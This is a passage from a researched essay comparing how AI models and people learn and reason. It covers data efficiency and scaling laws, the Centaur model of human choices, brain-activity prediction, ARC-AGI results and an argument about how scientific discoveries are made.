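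Patel's other reply is about how models learn after they have caught up with evolution. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies still hire hundreds of experts for each new skill. This is a good reason to doubt that earlier training explains everything, but it doesn't measure how much data the models need. A company that earns billions from a skill may buy far more examples than the minimum in order to make the model reliable.

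### What people bring to a new game

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game to measure how much prior knowledge helps players. They then altered it to remove clues that players normally rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, made ladders look different from one another, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. People finished the original in under two minutes. When the experimenters hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes, explored almost at random and often resorted to memorising moves.

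Dubey's team tested a learning program on a smaller version of the game. Making the objects unrecognisable hardly slowed the program, because it had never relied on knowing what they were. Much of people's advantage in the game therefore came from what they already knew about keys, ladders and falling. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge they inherited and how much they learned. It also didn't remove all of people's prior knowledge, since they still expected objects to persist and actions to have effects.

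The same argument applies to driving. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's and Tesla's systems have needed vastly more. The LessWrong essay answers that the teenager is adding one skill to nearly two decades of experience. Byrnes accepts this but thinks something is still missing. He points out that nobody can take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thinks some company would have done this if it were possible, because it would be far easier than what Waymo did.

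The essay blames the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, whereas the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if that is right, two years is far more than 20 hours, so Byrnes's point holds unless the rest of the model's training can substitute for a teenager's childhood, which nobody has demonstrated.

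### Learning inside a world model

People can also rehearse their actions. A learner with a world model, which predicts how its actions will change the world, can try many plans in imagination for each one it carries out. According to the LessWrong essay, this is the main thing that language-model training lacks.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, provides some support. It learns a model of each game, searches through imagined moves and goes back over old games to learn more from them. After about two hours of play on each game in a standard set of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times that of a human player. But it beat the human in only 15 of them. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player must explore, it scored about 100 points against roughly 70,000 for a person. Most of its failures were in games like this, where a person's knowledge of what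 is worth trying matters most.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned a model of the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely within that model. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training, and it used about a hundredth of the data that earlier systems had. It could also learn mostly from unlabelled video. With the players' keystrokes labelled for only 100 hours, its model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with labels for all of them.

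Byrnes questions whether imagined practice explains the human advantage. An earlier program, AlphaZero, played some 40 million games against itself. He argues that if a successor needs only 100 real games and imagines the rest, 40 million is still the relevant number. A person who replays a memory usually stops attending to the world, so rehearsal takes time away from new experience. This makes it unlikely that people rehearse on anything like the scale of these programs, unless the brain does most of it unconsciously and very fast, which Byrnes finds implausible.

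### Innate rewards

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested on Patel's podcast that evolution's main contribution was a set of reward signals. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of other people's attention steer what a child's brain learns about. Such signals could fit into a small genome and still determine which parts of the large amount of data it receives the brain uses.

The LessWrong essay's best evidence comes from programs that reward themselves for reaching unfamiliar situations. One of these, DeepMind's Agent57, beat a standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari set in 2020, including several where earlier programs had found almost no rewards. But it trained on billions of frames per game, and each billion is about six months of continuous play. Agent57 therefore shows that curiosity helps a program find rewards it would otherwise miss, but it is little evidence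 that curiosity lets a program learn from less data. Gwern doubts that children's curiosity is efficient, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times. According to the essay, Byrnes also thinks rewards explain only a small part of the gap and expects the answer to be an undiscovered form of learning with a world model.

### The size of the brain

Larger networks learn more from each token. The brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest language models are rumoured to have parameters, so its size might explain its efficiency. Patel argues that the scaling laws rule this out. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, named after their model Chinchilla, for the prediction error of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

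$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data.

Training takes computation roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A company that wants the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation should stop adjusting when a 1% increase in $N$ gains exactly what the matching 1% cut in $D$ loses. At that point

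$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

so the parameter term is $b/a$ times the data term. Now suppose that $N$ becomes infinite. The parameter term vanishes, and the data can shrink to some smaller amount $D'$ until the data term has grown to fill the space:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

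Hoffmann's exponents were $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, so unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit and corrected the exponents to about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives a factor of about 7. Patel's figure is roughly 10. The differences among these estimates hardly matter when the gap is a factor of at least 50,000.

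Companies often depart from this optimum by training small models on extra data, because small models are cheaper to run. These models would gain more from being larger. The smallest Llama 3.1, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu's constants, an infinitely large network would match its error with about 170 times less data. That is a much larger saving than the factor of 7 at the optimum, but the network would still need about 450 times as many tokens as a person gets by adulthood.

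Applying the formula to brains is doubtful for several reasons. Hoffmann's team fitted it to networks of up to about 16 billion parameters and recommended around 20 tokens for each parameter. A brain that hears 200 million words has about 750,000 synapses for each word, which is far outside the range they tested. One synapse may also be equivalent to more or less than one parameter. The formula also assumes that a network is trained on each text only once, with the training settings of 2022. According to the LessWrong essay, however, training on a text four times can be almost as good as having four times as much text.

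A deeper problem is that the formula predicts how well a network guesses the next token, which people are bad at. For a network with unlimited parameters trained on 200 million tokens, it gives the same error as for a compute-optimal network of about 55 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2. Gwern observes that even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do, so this may be roughly right about how well anyone could predict text after a human childhood. But the formula may not measure what makes people intelligent. If so, Patel can't use it to show that people are on a different scaling curve, and the LessWrong essay can't use it to attribute the brain's efficiency to its size.

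### Gwern's alternative

Gwern thinks size could matter much more under a different kind of training. In his view, current models learn too easily. They can reduce their error by memorising text and picking up statistical shortcuts, so training puts little pressure on them to find the simpler rules underneath. People forget most of what they read but generalise better from what they remember.

Gwern bases this on an effect called grokking. In the original experiments, a small network memorised the answers to arithmetic problems and failed on new ones. After much more training on the same problems, it began to solve the new ones, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a general procedure. He proposes to cause the same change in a language model with over 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. The training would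 repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Large steps would knock the network out of solutions that depend on exact memorised details, and small steps would let it settle into a better one.

Nobody has tested this at the scale he has in mind. He suggests starting with arithmetic and checking whether such training makes a small model improve faster on the hardest problems, even if it does worse on average. He acknowledges that a successful run would look like a failure until late in training. A negative result would therefore be hard to interpret, because a supporter could say that the network needed to be larger or to train for longer.

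In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how far a team with unlimited computing power could get on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a whole childhood. They combined larger networks, repeated passes over the data, much stronger penalties on large parameters, and averaging over several networks. This matched the performance of their standard method with about a fifth of the data. The result shows that the usual recipe wastes data, as Gwern says, but a factor of five is closer to the Chinchilla calculation than to the human advantage.

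### Learning a new skill from a few examples

All these comparisons count the data used to train a model. A model seems to learn far more like a person when it learns in context, from examples in its input. The LessWrong essay points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. The author compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" once and attaches it to a category she already has.

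The essay offers no measurements, but GPT-5's results on the blicket puzzles are consistent with this view, and so is a comparison in Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. The model received in its input a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. It then translated from English into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but was clearly worse than that person at translating from Kalamang into English. The comparison involved only one human learner, so it is only a rough guide.

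On tasks like these, the gap in sample efficiency nearly disappears, which supports the claim that much of it comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks. But the model doesn't retain the Kalamang it learned after the conversation ends, whereas a human learner can keep practising and may later find a related language easier. For skills that take months to learn, such as a trade, a model would have to fit everything it learned into its input or into notes, or go through further training, which again takes many examples.

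Language models also need a lot of data before they can learn quickly from examples. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by showing them examples in their input, but found that 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to develop reliably. They cite work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times Patel's figure for an entire childhood, and children can already learn from a few examples at age four.

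## People and models compared on the same tasks and in brain recordings

Models need far more data than children do, but they might still come to think like people. To look for similarities, researchers have compared models with the choices people make in psychology experiments and with recordings of their brains. They have also given people and models unfamiliar puzzles, where stored patterns should help little.

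### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used a single model, Centaur, to try to predict behaviour in many experiments. They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts, called Psych-101, record 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly pick one of two slot machines, and each line of the transcript gives the key they pressed and the points they won. The training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted an added set 0.15% as large.

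The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average error in predicting the participants' choices, using the same error measure that engineers reduce when they train a language model. A lower score is better. They then tested Centaur on experiments that differed more and more from those it was trained on.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised psychological model |
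|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, the scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64% for Centaur, 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur's advantage is modest but consistent, since it did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

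Some of the new tests were close to the training data in Psych-101, which included the spaceship version of the magic-carpet task and slot-machine experiments with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, but there the team could compare Centaur only with Llama. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone judging such a model has to examine its training data carefully.

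Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices and see their results, without giving it any human choices to continue from. In one slot-machine task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8). In another experiment, which used simple economic games, it predicted human players' behaviour correctly 64% of the time and artificial players' behaviour 35% of the time. The people in the original study were also worse at predicting artificial players.

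### Whether Centaur does the tasks

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one condition they removed the instructions. In another they kept only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, so Centaur would predict people's choices badly if it followed the order.

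Centaur's predictions became worse in every condition. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false order, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's habit of repeating or alternating choices. Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

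The order to output J is a weaker test than it appears, because the participant in the transcript still pressed other keys, and a sensible person trying to predict that participant would ignore the order too. The condition with only the keys is stronger evidence, because it shows how much Centaur can predict without knowing the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more broadly. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the input in 27 experiments. For each change, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained:

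$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score after the change}}{\ln k - \text{original score}},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing evenly among them. Removing the instructions left $R$ at 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw, and the results of their choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal list of the permitted answers, it was −0.26.

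This is good evidence that such models use the content of most experiments, and that Liu and Ding's four tasks were unusual. But the models probably use that content less than the result implies. A model that merely lacked information could guess evenly and score zero, so a negative score suggests that the altered text also confused the models.

Oh and Gobet found that even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments if enough trainable parameters were added. But on 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 specially trained models beat the best model without that training. Larger models did better on the new experiments, so Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, may transfer better than these models did.

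Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the payout rates swap. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most of a person's choices, but if it plays by itself it will never switch machines.

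Centaur switched only weakly when it played this game alone, and in some runs it never switched. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. This partly conflicts with the results of Binz and colleagues, who had used the same game but compared total winnings and a measure of exploration. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do. The evidence from the first game is less direct, because there Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a standard formula for human learning, not with people.

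Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, according to a *Science* news story quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that people's answers differed clearly from those of language models, including Centaur, when slight changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning.

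*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) interprets Centaur as performing the same task in all 160 experiments, which would fit many of these results. In each one, Centaur reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. It can predict that someone will forget a list of digits without having a limited memory itself, just as a novelist can predict what a frightened character will do without being frightened.

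### What prediction can contribute to a theory

Critics also object that Centaur explains nothing even where it predicts well. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the model proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably model any sufficiently regular data. Marcel Binz agreed in a New York Times interview (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet lead to a new theory of the mind, and said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, quotes him as saying that other researchers need to validate the model. The team behind the *Nature* paper had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's results when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

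Their paper does contain one example of how such a benchmark could help. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule did not, and in all of them the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert. The researchers used these cases to revise the rule into a weighted average of the two strategies, and this model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

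Binz and others have since assembled a larger collection of experiments, Psych-201. They found that training a language model to be an assistant consistently makes it less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) cites earlier research in which newer models lost human biases and behaved more rationally. If this continues, the most capable systems will be worse models of human thinking. That would undermine any forecast of better performance based on machines becoming more like people.

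### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings might reveal whether a model and a person share more than their outputs. In a typical experiment, people read sentences inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a slow and indirect measure of brain activity. Researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record the numbers in one of its layers. For each small region $v$ of the brain, they look for weights $w_v$ such that

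$$\hat{y}_v(s) = w_v \cdot x(s)$$

is close to the activity recorded for sentence $s$, where $x(s)$ is the list of numbers from the model. They fit the weights on some sentences and test them on others. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Researchers often divide it by a ceiling, which estimates the best correlation that noisy recordings allow.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues applied this method to 43 language models in 2021. The best came close to the ceiling on some datasets, and models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Schrimpf's team took this as a sign that the brain's language system may also be built for prediction, in line with predictive processing. However, the ceiling for their main fMRI dataset was a correlation of about 0.32, so even a model that reached it would have accounted for only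 about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth later questioned whether next-word prediction explains why language models predict brain activity. Within a single language model, the layers best at predicting the next word were worse at predicting brain activity than other layers. They suggested that language models predict brain activity because the models represent many features of language, and that a system trained for another purpose might represent those features too.

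In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets and found a more serious problem. The original method assigned sentences to the fitting and testing sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as one used for fitting. Because brain activity changes slowly, neighbouring recordings are similar whatever the person is reading. A simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. After the team separated the sets properly, sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the models had predicted on the main dataset.

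Later work suggests that any resemblance concerns language more than thought in general. In a 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, followed models of eight sizes through training. The match with the brain improved early, along with the models' grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Larger models had no reliable advantage once the researchers controlled for how many numbers they took from each model. Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues that found a steady improvement with size. The difference may come from that control, since a longer list of numbers makes it easier to find weights that fit the brain recordings.

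Binz and colleagues asked whether training a model on human behaviour makes it more like the brain. They used scans of 94 people doing the task with two cover stories, neither of which was in the training data. Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared, and far better than those of a standard psychological model. The second comparison is a little unfair because the psychological model has only a few variables, while Centaur supplies thousands of numbers. When people read sentences, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher than Llama's.

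In 2023, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin set out the general objection that a model can predict brain activity without working like the brain, because a different mechanism could make the same prediction. Researchers often commit a logical fallacy by reasoning that because a model that works like the brain would predict brain activity, a model that predicts brain activity must work like the brain. Bowers compares the model and the brain to an analogue and a digital clock, which show the same time by different means.

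A successful prediction can still be evidence of a shared mechanism without proving it. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the prediction would be to succeed if the mechanisms were different. Feghhi and Hadidi's results show that success would be quite likely, since even closeness in time can give a high score. The evidence would be stronger if a model also reproduced the results of experiments designed to distinguish between mechanisms.

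Models of vision often fail on such experiments. Bowers and Malhotra (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that deep networks explain almost none of psychology's findings about how people recognise objects, despite good scores on benchmarks. For example, in 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. People usually saw a cat, whereas standard networks tended to classify the pictures as elephants. Researchers who maintain the benchmarks replied that they could add more experiments of this kind.

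### Language and reasoning in the brain

Even a perfect model of the brain's language areas might not be a model of reasoning. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have shown that these areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond strongly when people read, listen or speak, but respond little to arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code. Those tasks rely more on other areas, including a network that becomes active for many kinds of difficult problems.

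People with brain damage provide evidence about which brain areas are necessary for a task. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language loss who couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do calculations in which order matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, and could follow brackets in arithmetic. In 2024, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson drew on such cases to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't require it.

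These findings make it risky to infer human-like reasoning from fluent language, since people can lose one and keep much of the other. A machine trained on text may still be able to learn to reason, because text contains proofs, plans and worked solutions, and a language model doesn't have to divide its work as the brain does. The findings also leave open whether people need language to acquire some kinds of reasoning in childhood, because the men in Varley's study had lost language as adults.

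In a 2025 study that compared reasoning more directly, Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and abstract visual puzzles. The models were designed to write out intermediate steps before answering. They tended to write more on problems that took people longer, both within each kind of problem and between kinds. The correspondence is impressive because nobody had trained the models to match people's response times. But a hard problem may need more steps from any solver, so the study can't show that people and models took the same steps.

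### Chollet's definition and the first ARC test

A model that has seen millions of logic puzzles may solve another one without much reasoning. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, addressed this problem in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high level of skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

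$$I = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\text{value} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met, and value is how much the skill counts. If one system needs a thousand times as much knowledge and practice as another to learn the same skill, its score on that task is a thousand times lower. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that can do certain jobs. As with Solomonoff's predictor, no computer can calculate them exactly, so the formula is a guide for designing tests.

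Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to let each object fall until it hits something. Chollet tried to require only the knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as an understanding of objects and small numbers. Each puzzle uses a different rule, and he kept some puzzles private so that developers couldn't train on them.

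Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI test for years. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Chollet argued that year that language models mostly retrieve and combine stored patterns, and that making them larger would not let them handle real novelty. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models had not.

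### Two harder versions

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. In 2025 it introduced ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules or use rules that depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

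| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
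| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |

On the same day as the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so it is the score to compare with earlier ones. The 99.9% came from a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its input during a long game.

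Readers interested in what a complete system can do may reasonably prefer the higher score, because companies sell models together with such software. The difference between the scores is informative for a comparison with human thinking, because a person playing a new game decides without outside help what to remember and forget. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with OpenAI's software, which suggests that problems with memory caused many of its failures without it. ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

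### Whether the models can handle novelty

These results show that systems trained by extracting patterns can solve some problems outside their training data. A model that had stored only puzzles and their answers couldn't reach 95% on puzzles with new rules.

The narrower claim that more text and larger networks were not enough by themselves still holds. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2025 without lengthy reasoning. The large gains came after companies added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Whether this counts against the scaling claim depends on whether "present methods" meant only the methods of 2020 or also those added since.

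Sceptics can reply that companies trained their models for these tests. OpenAI's o3 had trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, as the test's rules allowed. In 2025, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the correct ARC code for which number stands for which colour, although the code was not in the prompt, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC during training. Developers can also generate huge numbers of practice puzzles, so a private puzzle is usually fairly similar to at least one of them.

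In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung trained a very small network, with 7 million parameters, on ARC-style puzzles and altered copies of them, without any general text. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network is not generally intelligent, since it can't do anything else. The same scores would not prove that a chatbot is generally intelligent either, though they would be better evidence if the chatbot had not practised such puzzles.

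A new kind of test is fairer, at least until companies can prepare for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later. Its skill with grids hardly transferred to ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which people could solve without special preparation. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions and depends on memory. It is still strong evidence that a high score on one test of novelty did not mean the model could handle novelty in general.

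Scores may have risen from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months because models became better at exploring any new environment, or because companies trained them on many similar games. The first explanation predicts a higher score than the second on the first day of the next unfamiliar test. Chollet's definition divides by experience, so calculating how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned the games also requires knowing how much relevant practice it had, which companies rarely publish.

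The distinction matters less for common office work, since companies could train models for each job beforehand. A model would still do worse than people in situations nobody had prepared it for.

### Mitchell's tests of abstraction

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping its hoof, but it was responding to small movements by the people watching. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a cautionary tale about AI. She recommends studying models with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

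In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues created ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles. They grouped the puzzles by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and wrote several variations on each concept. Someone who understands a concept should be able to solve most of its variations. People got 91% of the puzzles right on average, while GPT-4 got about a third right, even on a version adapted for text.

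Martha Lewis and Mitchell used a similar approach with letter puzzles in 2024. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people change "ijk" to "ijl". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so solvers had to use the new order. People's accuracy stayed high, but several GPT models became less accurate, which would be expected if they relied partly on familiar sequences. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, not with the analogy itself. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to count the positions.

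By 2025, models could match people's accuracy on ConceptARC when they received the grids as text. Mitchell, Claas Beger and colleagues therefore asked models and people to state the rule behind each answer. The models' rules were more often than people's shortcuts that happened to fit the examples. For example, the text represents colours as numbers, so a model's rule might be to choose the object with the highest number when the intended rule is to choose the largest object. The shortcut gives the wrong answer when the largest object doesn't have the highest number.

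When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore overestimated their grasp of the concepts in text and underestimated it in pictures. A weakness of the method is that the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, and people can also be wrong about their own reasons.

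In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview from March 2026, Riley asked Mitchell whether language models were the best route to something like human intelligence. She answered that dealing with novelty requires world models and analogy, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came six months later, are evidence against her view if the model worked out how each game behaves, but much weaker evidence if it relied on shortcuts. Researchers could test this by changing only a game's appearance, then only its rules, and seeing which change makes the model fail.

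## Whether new discoveries can come from existing data

Scientists and inventors look for answers that nobody has yet, unlike the answer to a puzzle or game, which its designer knows in advance. They sometimes start from a belief that most of the evidence seems to contradict. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people can make discoveries this way and that systems built to predict from existing data can't. If they are right, the pattern-extraction view leaves out how people produce new knowledge, and the scaling claim is doubtful for any definition of AGI that includes original research.

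### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg, who teach at business schools, begin with a common standard of rationality, that the strength of a belief should match the weight of the evidence. They call this match data-belief symmetry. There is an asymmetry when someone believes more than the evidence supports, or believes something that it contradicts. Psychologists usually study such beliefs as biases. Felin and Holweg argue that some of them are necessary for new knowledge, through a process that goes roughly like this:

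1. Someone forms a belief that the existing data don't support.
2. They develop a theory of what would cause it to come true.
3. From the theory they work out which problems to solve and which data would be relevant.
4. They run experiments, which produce data that didn't exist before.
5. The new data support the belief or give them a reason to drop it.

On this account a language model can't begin to make a discovery, because it has only past text and gives the most weight to whatever that text repeats most often. Felin and Holweg imagine a model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Nearly all the astronomy in its training text would put the Earth at the centre, so the model would reject Galileo's view as a delusion. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

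### The case of heavier-than-air flight

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and the heaviest, such as turkeys and bustards, struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought powered human flight was impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash in 1896. In October 1903 Samuel Langley's piloted machine failed in front of a crowd. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks later.

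Wilbur Wright had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, Wilbur and his brother Orville studied how birds position their wings when they turn. They requested records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and asked why each had failed. They concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high, so they built a wind tunnel and measured how wings of different shapes performed at different angles, which they could not have learned by reading.

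Felin and Holweg conclude that no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight. They admit that their example is a belief that turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or deluded.

### Whether the Wrights reasoned differently in kind

The evidence against flight was weaker than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before the one that killed him, and in 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered aircraft of Langley's flew more than half a mile. Past failures also didn't count for much, because most early designs would have failed whether or not a better one could fly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt had a 95% chance of failing if flight was possible and a 100% chance if it wasn't. Twenty independent failures would multiply the odds in favour of flight by

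$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Someone who started at even odds would still give flight a 26% chance.

The Wrights also didn't need to think success likely in order to try. An attempt that costs $c$ and would be worth $V$ if it succeeded is worth making, on average, when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$pV > c.$$

By common estimates, the Wright brothers spent about $1,000 up to their first powered flight, and the US Army paid them $30,000 for an aeroplane in 1909. On those figures alone, and leaving aside the danger, a one-in-thirty chance of success would have been enough to justify the spending. Felin and Holweg measure a belief by someone's willingness to act on it, but that willingness also depends on what success would be worth.

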